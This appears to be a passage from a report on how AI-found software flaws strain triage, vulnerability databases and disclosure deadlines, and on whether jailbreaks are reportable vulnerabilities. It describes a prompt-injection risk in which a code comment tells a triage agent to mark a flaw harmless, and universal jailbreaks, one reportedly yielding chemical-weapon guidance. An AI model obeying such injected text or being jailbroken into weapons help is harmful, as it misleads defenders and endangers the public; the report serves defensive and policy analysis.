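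Even the correct reports took a lot of time. Stenberg filed them as separate public issues over several days to avoid overwhelming his colleagues. Most included a reproducer and many included a patch, but the texts were too long, and a person usually had to work out the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when he wrote on 18 November, and nobody had looked at another 23 ordinary bugs from the same email. He points out that no user had ever run into most of these problems. He may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

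The May scan with Claude Mythos had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Three of its five "confirmed" flaws were limitations already described in curl's documentation, according to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開* (2026). The model had apparently read the code correctly but misjudged what behaviour curl guarantees its users.

### How a backlog grows

A backlog grows by the number of reports that arrive minus the number that the team finishes. If a project receives ten reports a week and can check seven, 36 will be waiting after twelve weeks, and a new one will wait about five weeks to be checked. If better tools then double the arrivals to 20 a week, the backlog will grow by 13 a week instead of three, which is more than four times as fast.

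Reports of ordinary bugs also take up the security team's time. If each report takes two hours to check and one in nine is a vulnerability, as in curl's batch, the team spends 18 hours for every vulnerability it confirms. The other bugs may be worth fixing, but they didn't need to go through the security team.

Anthropic's figures follow the same pattern. By late May it had sent maintainers 1,596 of 23,019 candidates in roughly 60 days. Garrity estimated that sending the whole list at that pace would take about 2.4 years if Claude found nothing more. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic sent about 21 findings a day while the number of candidates grew by about 91 a day, so the unsent backlog rose from 21,423 to 32,879. Sending that backlog at the new pace would take more than four years, again assuming no new findings.

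Many candidates will turn out not to be worth reporting, so these estimates overstate the useful work that remains. But someone has to check each candidate to find out whether it is worth reporting, and checking is even slower than sending reports. On 8 October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidates and had manually reviewed about 6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine. By 2 November it had nearly 9,000 more candidates but had reviewed only a few hundred more. Sending unreviewed findings to maintainers who agree to take them moves the checking from Anthropic to those maintainers.

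A company that scans its own code can also slow the rate at which reports arrive. Google Cloud's *Vulnerability management with AI* advises deciding which systems to scan first, so that the results don't overwhelm the people who check them. Open-source maintainers have less control, since anyone can scan their code.

### Fewer second opinions on severity

Triage continues after a flaw becomes public. A company that reads a new CVE has to find out whether it runs the affected product and decide how soon to patch it. Many companies have relied on the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) for help with this. Analysts at NIST, the US standards agency, aimed to add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products to every CVE in the database.

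On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to add details to every CVE in its database, a process it calls enrichment. It now enriches only those that meet its priority criteria. It still lists the others, but labels them "Lowest Priority" and sets no date for analysing them. NIST (2026) attributes the change to a rise in submissions, which grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025 and were nearly a third higher again in early 2026. Its analysts enriched almost 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but could not clear the backlog. NIST moved backlogged entries from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. The backlog did not include flaws in the government's catalogue of those known to be under attack, which NIST has always put first.

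The announcement doesn't mention AI, and much of that growth came before models were good at finding flaws. The 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic are only about 0.5% of the 93,450 that VulnCheck counts for 2026. Other researchers use AI without this being recorded, so AI's real share is likely higher, but nobody has a good figure.

Without the product list, a new CVE is harder for a company to match against its inventory automatically. Staff may have to read the advisory and work out which versions the company runs. This adds a lot of triage for a large company with thousands of programs, and a small company may miss the entry.

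NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CVE's issuer has already provided one. It says this avoids duplicated effort, but the second score did reveal disagreements. In one case listed in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 08/19/2026* (2026), VulnCheck, which also issues CVEs, had rated an attack as highly complex and as reaching beyond the vulnerable component. The NVD analyst found no special condition that made the attack difficult and no security boundary that it crossed. The change in complexity raises the score and the change in scope lowers it, so a reader with only VulnCheck's version could have overestimated or underestimated the flaw's severity.

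Companies can still email NIST to ask for a score or enrichment, which it will provide as resources allow. This works for the occasional important flaw, but someone must first notice that an unscored or badly scored entry matters, and scores were supposed to help people do that.

### Models as triagers

If people can't keep up with what models find, other models could do some of the checking. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, has run a system like this for ten months, which Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026) describes. One agent maps the code and drafts a threat model, which a person reviews before the other agents start. Other agents then find where outside input enters the program, gather the surrounding permission checks, and propose possible flaws. Several more agents, which Mandiant sets to vary in their reasoning,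 assess each proposed flaw, and a last agent sorts the results into confirmed, disproven or rejected.

A Mandiant consultant then tries to reproduce every "confirmed" finding by running the exploit, and rejects the finding if the exploit fails. Google Cloud considers this step central because it catches wrong assumptions made by the model, according to SecurityBrief US.

The system found more than 100 verified, high-severity flaws in two days, while Mandiant was investigating the theft of a company's code. This is good evidence that models can narrow a search quickly when experts are ready to check the results. Over the ten months, the system produced tens of thousands of findings and 12 CVEs, with about a dozen more flaws in disclosure. The ratio of CVEs to findings isn't a fair measure of accuracy, because flaws in a company's private code don't normally get a CVE. The share of "confirmed"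 findings that the consultants rejected would be a better measure, but it can't be calculated from these totals.

Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos could write code to trigger a suspected bug, run it, and revise its theory when the test failed. In Cloudflare's own audit process, agents also try to disprove each finding, and a fresh agent then checks the remaining findings against the source code. According to a summary on sysdesign-wiki, the checking agent uses a different model and can't add findings of its own. Cloudflare also separately assesses whether the code has a bug and whether an attacker can reach that bug from outside.

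Separating those questions seems sensible because most of the reports curl received identified a real bug but wrongly called it a vulnerability. It is less clear whether a model can answer the reachability question well enough. Google's open-source tool Mantis, covered in InfoQ's *Google Mantis* (2026), and the research system *OpenAnt* (2026) both add stages that check or test a model's findings, so several teams have independently reached similar designs. Most of the evidence so far that these designs work comes from the people who built them.

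Models are weak at rating severity. The outside firms gave the same severity rating as Claude to 88% of the 1,868 findings that both had rated, but they called only 170 of Claude's 302 critical findings critical. The gap with maintainers was wider; among findings that had ratings from both sides in September, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high and the maintainers 51.3%, by Garrity's count. Anthropic attributes this gap to project-specific rules that maintainers apply and Claude does not have when it rates a flaw. If so, giving the model a reviewed threat model, as Apache did, should help. Garrity would like to see the CVSS components behind each rating, so that outsiders could tell where Claude goes wrong.

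Models can also reject real flaws. According to SecurityBrief US, Google's guidance proposes that an agent first try to prove its finding in an isolated sandbox, and that the team discard the ticket if the exploit fails. The guidance also warns about missed weaknesses, and the PHP flaw would have failed such a test in 2024. It is therefore better to move a report down the queue after a failed exploit than to delete it.

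The triage system itself also poses a security risk. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, Mandiant, 2026) discusses the use of privileged AI agents in triage. Such an agent is open to prompt injection. For instance, an attacker could write a code comment telling it to mark a flaw as harmless. A triage agent should therefore run in a sandbox without passwords or publishing rights, and it shouldn't be able to close a report on its own.

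For most projects, the safest use of a model is to reproduce flaws, suggest likely duplicates and rank the reports. A maintainer can then decide whether a flaw is reachable and how severe it is, with the reproduction test already done. The project should also have a person recheck a random sample of the reports that the model ranked lowest, perhaps twenty a month. This would let the project estimate how many real flaws the model misses, which the published figures on AI triage mostly leave out.

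## How long to wait before publishing a flaw found with AI

Project Zero, the Google team that hunts for serious flaws in widely used software, popularised giving vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Google (2015) adopted the same deadline across the company as a "middle-of-the-road" choice. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports, allowed vendors 120 days at the time.

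A 90-day wait makes sense if other people are unlikely to find the flaw while the vendor works on it, and if the vendor needs weeks to produce a fix. It also helps if attackers are slow to turn a fix into an attack, because users then have time to install it. Google never fully believed the first condition, arguing in 2015 that sophisticated attackers often already knew of the flaws its researchers found in prominent targets. But few attackers were that capable, and vendors learned to meet the deadline. By 2020 they were fixing 97.7% of reports from Google's Project Zero within 90 days, according to Security Magazine.

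### How often someone else finds the same flaw

In April 2026 Stanley raised his doubts about secrecy on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, replied that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs are reported more than once. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel maintainer, replied that different groups report the same kernel bug within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

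These are impressions, and Bagnall didn't say how far apart the repeat reports were. A third within a month would be alarming, much more so than a third within a year.

The most extreme case comes from Himanshu Anand, a firewall analyst at Cloudflare, whose argument against the 90-day window appears in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. In April he reported a flaw that let anyone buy from an online store without paying, and the vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. The flaw was probably easy to find, and Anand presumably chose the example because it was striking. The vendor was also slow, since it had ten earlier reports and could have protected every customer by changing its own site.

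Separate teams also find the same harder flaws. Wiz, for example, found both PHP flaws independently of Calif. Google's fifteenfold rise in duplicate reports is weaker evidence of rediscovery, because a programme that receives more reports will also receive more duplicates. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no rate.

All of this counts only people who reported what they found. Nobody can answer Anand's question about how many others found the store's flaw and kept quiet.

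Stanley also worries that AI services could leak undisclosed flaws. If a company trains its models on users' prompts, a maintainer who asks a chatbot for help with a secret flaw might make it easier for other users to find. He suggests keeping models away from patches and advisories for flaws under embargo. He gives no example of such a leak, and maintainers who followed his advice would lose some of the help that makes faster fixes possible.

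### A simple model of rediscovery

Suppose that other people find a flaw independently of each other, at an average rate of r times a day. The chance that at least one of them finds it during T days of secrecy is then:

P = 1 − exp(−rT)

The rates in this table are illustrative. The lowest might suit a flaw that few people are looking for. The other two match Bagnall's estimate, which could mean that a third of flaws are found by someone else within 90 days or within 30.

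| Rate per day (illustrative) | 7 days | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | under 1% | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| 0.0045 | 3% | 13% | 24% | 33% |
| 0.0135 | 9% | 33% | 56% | 70% |

Cutting the window from 90 days to 30 reduces the chance of rediscovery by about three percentage points at the lowest rediscovery rate and by 37 at the highest. The case for a shorter window therefore depends heavily on this rate, which nobody has measured well.

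Real flaws are also found at different rates. The online store received ten more reports in six weeks, or about 0.24 a day, which gives an 81% chance of a second finder within a week. Finders aren't really independent either, because when a company releases a better model, many people may point it at the same code in the same few days. Even a short period of secrecy could therefore fail.

### From fix to attack

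Anand also tested how quickly an attack can follow a fix. After React, a widely used framework for building websites, released several security patches, he used a language model to build a working exploit from them in 30 minutes. He says experienced engineers used to need days. This is one account from someone with more than ten years in security, so it doesn't show that a beginner could do the same. But Project Zero has reached a similar view. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) calls zero time between patch and exploit "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior".

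The most cited case is the broken embargo on "Dirty Frag", a pair of Linux kernel flaws that let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag*, Hyunwoo Kim reported the flaws privately on 29 and 30 April 2026 and sent patches to the kernel's networking mailing list. Kim says the fix for one flaw reached the public code on 5 May. On 7 May he gave the details to the Linux distributions on their private list. Publication was planned for 12 May, but somebody else published an exploit on 7 May.

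Kim then published everything, with the distributions' agreement. None of them had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

The Decoder blames people who had independently discovered the same class of flaw. But SiCk (2026), who published one of the exploits, says in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that he worked from the public fix, had no contact with anyone in the embargo, and didn't know its end date. If so, the case is good evidence that attacks follow fixes quickly, but poor evidence of rediscovery. The fix had been public for two days before the embargo began, so the embargo could protect only the explanation of the flaw. SiCk describes only his own exploit, and other people may have found the flaw independently. He doesn't mention using AI.

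### How long fixes take

Vendors still often need weeks to produce a fix, although some projects are much faster. According to ITPro, Silvanovich says that volunteer-run projects took less than 30 days to fix all but one of the bugs Project Zero reported to them in 2026, and 31 days to fix the other. But Project Zero sends unusually clear reports, and the figure leaves out companies. PHP's maintainers needed about ten weeks, even with plenty of outside help.

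Anthropic has had less success enforcing its 90-day deadline. In November it admitted that some high- and critical-severity flaws had passed the deadline without being made public, and it gave those maintainers another 30 days. It was about to replace the 90-day deadline with a shorter one.

A hurried fix can introduce a new flaw. *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (Schaumann, 2026) quotes Kim's claim that the Dirty Frag patch of 5 May accidentally did this, and that the new flaw stayed open for about nine days. The people who published the new flaw claimed it also affected older versions, so the patch may not have caused it.

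### The new deadlines

Since 2021 Project Zero had followed its "90+30" rule. The vendor had 90 days to release a fix, and if it did, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* describes the extra month as time for businesses to install the fix. A vendor that was nearly finished on day 90 could ask for 14 more days.

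On 13 November 2026 Project Zero replaced this with "Full X", under which it publishes X days after the report, whether or not a fix exists. X is now 90, and falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. There is no longer a 14-day extension.

One exception is for flaws under active attack, which come under a separate Google policy that Google Project Zero describes as a seven-day deadline. Project Zero may publish early if others have already revealed the details, and will do so if the vendor asks. It will also continue to make rare exceptions for hardware, as it did for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

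Project Zero adopted a fixed publication date partly for administrative reasons. It now finds several flaws a week in targets where it once found a few a year, and it often had to argue with a vendor about whether a flaw counted as fixed. Some vendors now respond by temporarily switching off the affected code, which makes it harder to judge whether the flaw is fixed. A fixed date lets Project Zero automate publication.

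Anthropic's new deadlines apply to flaws it reports to others from 1 January 2027. It will allow 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, instead of 90, and will share details earlier if a patch comes out first. It will generally wait another 30 days after a patch, down from 45, before publishing full technical details. Anthropic lists several ways in which the dates can move:

- A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days.
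- A flaw under active attack has a seven-day target, with seven more days possible.
- Anthropic will agree a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard.
- If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and the original deadline still applies.
- If one pattern affects many projects, Anthropic aims to warn all of them before the finding becomes public.

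In June 2025, OpenAI instead left its timelines "open-ended by default" and reserved the right to publish, for example in the public interest. It expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which maintainers might need longer to fix properly. Anthropic also expected more bugs, but gave more weight to the chance that somebody else would find them. OpenAI's policy predates nearly all the evidence from 2026, and the company may have revised it since, so a maintainer who receives a report from OpenAI should ask which deadline applies.

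Some open-source projects have shortened their own disclosure periods. GNOME (2026), which develops a Linux desktop, set a 30-day deadline for issues reported from 1 August 2026. The security group for CPAN, the main archive of Perl software, cut its default embargo from 28 days to 14 (CPANSec, *Revised disclosure delay*, 2026).

### A flaw patched on day 47

Suppose a finder reports a high-severity flaw on day 0 and the vendor releases a patch on day 47. Nobody is exploiting the flaw, and the vendor replies to the finder's emails. The table shows when the details would become public under each policy.

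| Policy | Details appear | Compared with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 90+30 (old rule) | Day 77 | 30 days after |
| Project Zero, Full 90 (now) | Day 90 | 43 days after |
| Project Zero, Full 60 (from February 2027) | Day 60 | 13 days after |
| Project Zero, Full 30 (from January 2028) | Day 30 | 17 days before |
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | Full technical details around day 92 | 45 days after |
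| Anthropic, reports from 2027 | Day 30; full technical details around day 77 | 17 days before; 30 days after |
| Anthropic from 2027, with a 14-day extension | Day 44; full technical details around day 77 | 3 days before; 30 days after |
| OpenAI, 2025 policy | No set date | OpenAI decides |

Project Zero's current rule keeps the details of this flaw secret for 13 days longer than the old one did. The same is true of any flaw that a vendor fixes before day 60. The November change therefore puts pressure only on slow vendors, and the window won't get shorter for quick ones until February.

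Anthropic's policy has two dates because it distinguishes "details" from "full technical details", but it doesn't define the difference. A notice on day 30 that named only the product and the type of flaw would let users take precautions, but attackers would also learn where to search with their own models. If the flaw were of medium severity, the deadline would be day 45, two days before the patch. A 14-day extension would let the patch come out first.

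PHP's maintainers released their fix 71 days after a Calif researcher identified the exploitable flaw. If the waiting period had started when the researcher identified it, a 60-day rule would have made the flaw public 11 days before the fix, and a 30-day rule 41 days before. Anthropic could have used its exception for unusually complex fixes, but Full 30 has no standing exception of that kind for software.

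The rediscovery model gives a rough estimate of the risk. If we use the highest rate in the earlier table and assume, again for illustration, that one finder in ten is an attacker, there is a 6% chance that an attacker finds the flaw before the patch on day 47 if everyone stays quiet until then. If the deadline gets the vendor to finish by day 30, the chance falls to 4%. But if the vendor misses the deadline and still patches on day 47, every attacker can read about an unpatched flaw for 17 days.

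On those numbers, it would take about 40 sped-up fixes to make up for one missed deadline, or about four if every finder were an attacker. The calculation leaves out users who protect themselves once they know about a flaw, for example by switching off the affected feature. CPANSec gives that as a reason to publish even when no fix exists. Still, a short deadline helps mostly by getting vendors to fix flaws faster, and it can do real harm when they can't.

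### Whether severity should set the date

Project Zero ignores severity when it sets a publication date. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do, but not how likely attackers are to find it. This is mostly right, although attackers presumably look hardest for the flaws most valuable to them.

The expected harm from keeping a flaw secret depends on both the chance that an attacker finds it and the damage that would follow, so a minor flaw can reasonably stay secret for longer. Deadlines that vary with severity also help a maintainer who has ten reports and time to fix three. Vendors told Project Zero that an overly strict deadline would push them to fix its bugs ahead of more severe ones reported by others.

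Project Zero and Anthropic disagree less in practice than it seems. Project Zero reports only flaws with substantial severity and a demonstrated effect on security, so it would rarely use a longer deadline for minor flaws. Anthropic reports flaws of every severity, so it has more reason to set different deadlines by severity.

Anthropic's system also has a weakness. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating over its own, so a maintainer who lowers a flaw from high to medium gets 15 more days before publication. Maintainers already rate far fewer of Anthropic's findings high or critical than Claude does. Most of that disagreement is probably honest, but the new policy gives an overworked maintainer a reason to choose the lower rating.

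### Whether a delay after the patch still protects anyone

Project Zero thinks waiting an extra 30 days after a patch to publish a write-up has become worse than useless. It believes attackers can get what they need from the patch almost immediately, so withholding the write-up gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic has kept a 30-day delay, and so has Google in its programme for flaws in its own products, although Google publishes those reports mainly so that researchers can learn from them.

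A delay doesn't stop a skilled attacker with a good model, but it may prevent attacks by people who would only run a finished exploit. Bagnall, in his reply to Stanley, called these "opportunistic low-skill attacks". Such attackers probably become fewer as models improve, but some surely remain. Neither Google nor Anthropic offers a fair test, which would compare attacks on similar flaws with and without a delay.

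Waiting also makes defenders' work harder, because without the technical details a company may not be able to check whether someone has already used the flaw against it. Anthropic's policy allows it to publish sooner if that would help defenders detect or stop attacks, and to wait longer when a patch is unusually hard to install.

If the details of a flaw stay private until the deadline, a vendor with a 30-day deadline that releases a fix on day 10 gives its users 20 days to install it before publication. Some companies won't install it even in that time. Ivan Milenkovic of the security firm Qualys points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* that a company that patches monthly is now slower than disclosure.

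### Whether short deadlines exhaust maintainers

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, fears that under Project Zero's new policy maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up". Vendors raised a related worry with Project Zero, that a company may stop trying if it knows it can't meet a deadline. This is one reason the 30-day rule doesn't start until 2028.

Project Zero's record with volunteer projects is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show what other work those volunteers put aside to fix its bugs in time. A deadline can change which flaw a team fixes first, but it doesn't give the team more time. The volunteers also have to deal with everyone else's reports, and Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told ITPro that there would be too many for teams to handle even if the volume stopped growing.

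Long embargoes also tire maintainers. Stanley, whose projects allow embargoes of up to 90 days, says their processes are "bursting at the seams" with so many private reports. GNOME has found that people who aren't regular maintainers sometimes try to fix an issue once it has a CVE, but they can't help while the report is confidential. GNOME thinks a 30-day deadline would probably have suited it better even without the increase in AI-generated reports.

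A short deadline can relieve a project that has outsiders willing to help, but it can burden one that depends on a single tired volunteer. The quality of the report matters too. Silvanovich says Project Zero's policy assumes reports as good as its own, and that vendors can reasonably treat poor ones differently. A stranger who sends unreviewed model output isn't entitled to set the same deadline.

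### Whether embargoes are worth keeping

The Linux kernel's developers have gone furthest in giving up secrecy. Their documentation's *Security bugs* page tells anyone who found a bug with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, defends the rule in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*, calling such bugs "pretty much by definition not secret".

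The developers ask reporters to keep only the reproducer out of public view, and to send it privately if a maintainer wants it. This protects users only if attackers can't write their own reproducer from the description, and that assumption is becoming weaker.

GNOME calls the kernel's approach "pretty extreme" and unkind to maintainers, who may feel they have to drop everything for each new report. The kernel has many paid developers and can often merge a fix within days. A smaller project that copied the rule could leave flaws public and unfixed for months.

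Willy Tarreau, another kernel maintainer, told Stanley that embargoes "now play against security", because users stay exposed while everyone waits. He now merges the fix and removes unnecessary details from the accompanying note. Yves-Alexis Perez objected in his reply to Stanley that this also hides security fixes from the people who package software for others, who already miss some. Kroah-Hartman answered that they would be able to follow the reports that EU law will require, but said that was 18 months away. Quiet fixes may also help attackers more than defenders, since an attacker can have a model read every change to a project's code, while a small distribution probably can't afford to.

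Bagnall makes the best argument for keeping embargoes. If attackers can build an exploit from a patch within minutes, it matters more that every distributor releases the patch at the same time. He also doubts that every project needs the same process, because some workstations install updates without anyone noticing, while upgrading a large cloud system can be a full-time job.

An embargo for this purpose can be short. Openwall, which hosts the distributions' private list, counted 44 embargoes from January to July 2025, and half of them lasted about seven days or less. The kernel's developers will hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, if distributors need time to test it and prepare its release. At the highest rate in the rediscovery table, the chance that someone else finds the flaw is 9% over a week and 70% over 90 days.

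The timing of the embargo matters as much as its length. The kernel's developers advise reporters to contact the distributions' list only after maintainers have accepted a fix. If the flaw is still secret, the best time to do so is just before the fix enters the public code. Kim told the distributions two days after the fix went in, when anyone reading the code could already see what had changed.

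## Whether a jailbreak counts as a reportable vulnerability

A disclosure deadline only puts pressure on a vendor that accepts it has received a vulnerability report, and vendors and finders disagree about whether a jailbreak counts as one. They seldom have this disagreement about memory bugs, though they do argue about how serious a given bug is. Several large model providers do not accept jailbreak reports, and those that pay for them do so only in a few subject areas.

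The finder of a jailbreak may have nowhere to report it if no programme covers it, and may have to sign away the right to discuss it if one does.

### Vulnerabilities and flaws

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability in two parts. The first covers a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, which in practice means reading or changing something they shouldn't, or taking a system offline. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a toxin does none of these, since the model still works and no customer's data has leaked.

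The second half gives the finder a better case, because it covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A provider that forbids help with biological weapons and enforces the ban with a filter has an explicit policy, and the jailbreak violates it. People can still disagree about whether that policy is a security policy.

Another rule counts against most jailbreaks. Organisations that issue CVE identifiers should not normally treat getting past "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability. Refusal training and output filters fit that description quite well, since everyone expects them to miss something. The rule has exceptions for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective and for specific flaws in their implementation. A single prompt that gets through would probably not meet either exception,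 but a method that defeats a filter on almost every request might.

Some other rules help the finder. An issuer can't refuse an identifier solely because the technology is AI, and should assign one whether or not a fix exists. If it can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should still assign one. Issuers should also accept a supplier's judgement that its product has a vulnerability, so a provider that wanted a CVE for a jailbreak could very likely get one, though an outsider would find it much harder.

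NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to models at all. NVIDIA argues that a model is behaving as expected when an attacker extracts training data from it, and that the protection has to go into the system around the model. According to CVE Board minutes, the board's AI working group similarly thinks most issues arise in applications of models. This view seems right for prompt injection but is less convincing for a jailbreak of a hosted model, because the provider usually runs both the model and the filters around it.

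In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed a wider term, "flaw", for any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Intent is the system's stated purpose and how well it should perform, and scope is the boundary of what it is meant to do, including its known limitations. The vendor writes both into a model card, the document that describes a model to its users.

Under this definition, the same jailbreak can be a flaw in one model and not in another. If a developer promises in a chatbot's model card that it won't help with weapons, getting such help from it reveals a flaw. If a developer releases a base model with no protections and describes it that way, getting the same help doesn't reveal a flaw, because the developer made no such promise. The definition also covers problems such as demographic bias, which are hard to fit into the CVE definition.

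The obvious weakness is that the vendor writes the card. Cattell and colleagues would let the vendor exclude known issues that it can't or doesn't intend to resolve in the next year, and it could list jailbreaks among them. They propose two checks. A finder could appeal a rejection to an independent panel, which could also look at data the vendor considers too sensitive to show the finder. And if enough people used a model for something the vendor hadn't planned, the card would have to cover that use. The panel would still have little to enforce if the vendor had promised almost nothing in the card.

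### What 264 AI vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined what companies accept in practice. They merged product lists in nine AI categories from Gartner, a market research firm, into a list of 264 companies. They looked for each company's disclosure policy in a directory of security.txt files, on the main bounty platforms, through web searches and on the company's own website.

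They found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that provide models, only 8% had no channel and 48% mentioned AI. Among data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel.

The researchers then recorded which AI flaws the policies listed as in or out of scope. These are some of their counts:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
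|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its design) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The researchers' 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks comes from only three mentions out of eleven, so a handful of companies could change it a lot. Their data also end in August 2025, before several of the current programmes began.

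Most companies with a reporting channel didn't mention AI, so a finder can't tell whether they would refuse a report about it. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has patched a prompt injection flaw even though its policy doesn't mention AI. The study also leaves out most small firms that add a bought-in chatbot to their website, and Piao and colleagues think those firms are further behind.

Vendors tend to accept a flaw when the policy describes what the attacker gains, such as another customer's data, and to exclude it when the policy names a technique or a kind of output. A finder whose jailbreak also gives access to another person's account would therefore do better to start the report with that access.

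### Why vendors leave jailbreaks out

One objection to accepting jailbreaks is that nobody can fully fix them. OpenAI's policy, as Piao and colleagues quote it, excludes model security issues because they are not standalone vulnerabilities that "can be fixed directly". Google told finders that fully mitigating jailbreaks may be infeasible. In a bounty programme, a report normally ends with an engineer closing a ticket, and retraining a model doesn't fit that process well.

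But a provider can still use the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) claims that companies can usually fix a particular jailbreak once they learn of it, and that some methods let them block a whole class from a few examples. Both writers work in AI safety, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release, so they have relevant experience and a stake in the answer. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* adds that because nobody will ever fully solve the problem, organisations need a standard way to discuss severity so that they know what to tackle first. Companies already accept reports of software bugs, even though software will always have more of them.

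If a programme counts every rewording of a jailbreak as a new finding, one person with a script can send hundreds of reports. Research by Barton-Cooper and Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. That is alarming, and it helps explain why a company might hesitate to offer a large reward for each one.

The CVE rules offer partial guidance on how to count variants of a jailbreak. Under these rules, an issuer should consider whether two problems can be fixed independently, and should assign a single identifier if it isn't sure. A jailbreak programme could likewise pay once for all the variants that one fix stops. But it may not be clear which variants those are until the provider has changed the filter and tried them again. The programme would have to delay part of the payment, or accept that it will sometimes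 pay twice for the same problem.

Vendors also argue that jailbreaks do little harm. Piao and colleagues quote Google's reason, which was that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". The researchers compare this to a spell-checker correcting the spelling in an abusive letter, which nobody reports as a bug.

This is a good argument about most jailbreaks people post online. It fails for the dangerous ones, because the user is the attacker and the harm falls on somebody else. Providers also spend money on filters for weapons and hacking requests, which suggests they think the answers could do damage.

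### Why a closed door is risky

The case for accepting jailbreaks rests partly on real misuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attack planning, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These reports show that dangerous people are trying to misuse models, but they are weaker evidence of how much the models helped or whether an outside researcher would have found the same jailbreaks first.

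A stronger reason to treat jailbreaks as reportable vulnerabilities is that people who find them have no safe alternative to reporting them to the provider. Someone who finds a software flaw and gets no answer can publish it, and users can at least switch off the affected feature. If someone publishes a working jailbreak for weapons information, the public can't protect itself, and attackers can use the jailbreak until the provider reacts.

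In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now called SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. He and Gleave also tried Google's in-product reporting, which lets users mark an answer as unsafe but gives them nowhere to describe the method that produced it and sends no acknowledgement.

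The claim that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons is slightly overstated. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, excludes adversarial testing of models from its security programme but gives a separate email address for jailbreaks. That address offers less assurance, however, because Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days but makes no specific promise about jailbreak reports sent there. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they needed personal contacts to get findings noticed.

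A provider could reasonably worry that an open inbox would fill up with trivial reports, such as screenshots of a chatbot swearing. This seems likely, since curl's team got far more reports than it could comfortably check. A short form and a published threshold for what counts as reportable would keep out many of them, though someone would still have to read what came in.

### Who takes jailbreaks now

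Terms change often, so finders should read the current version before they test anything. Piao and colleagues counted 205 changes to AI terms at 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) covers universal jailbreaks that defeat its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it runs alongside its most capable models. Accepted applicants get free access to a test version of the model and a set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic pays more when the model's answers are more detailed and accurate, which it judges by its own internal rubric.

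Anthropic also runs a more open programme for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit, and finders can report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities. They may be right, but there is also a decent reason to treat the subjects differently, which is that many more people work on defending computers than on defending against biological weapons, so more defenders can use the details.

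OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for risks that don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. It accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms and invites researchers to apply. The company may reward other flaws case by case if they could directly lead to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

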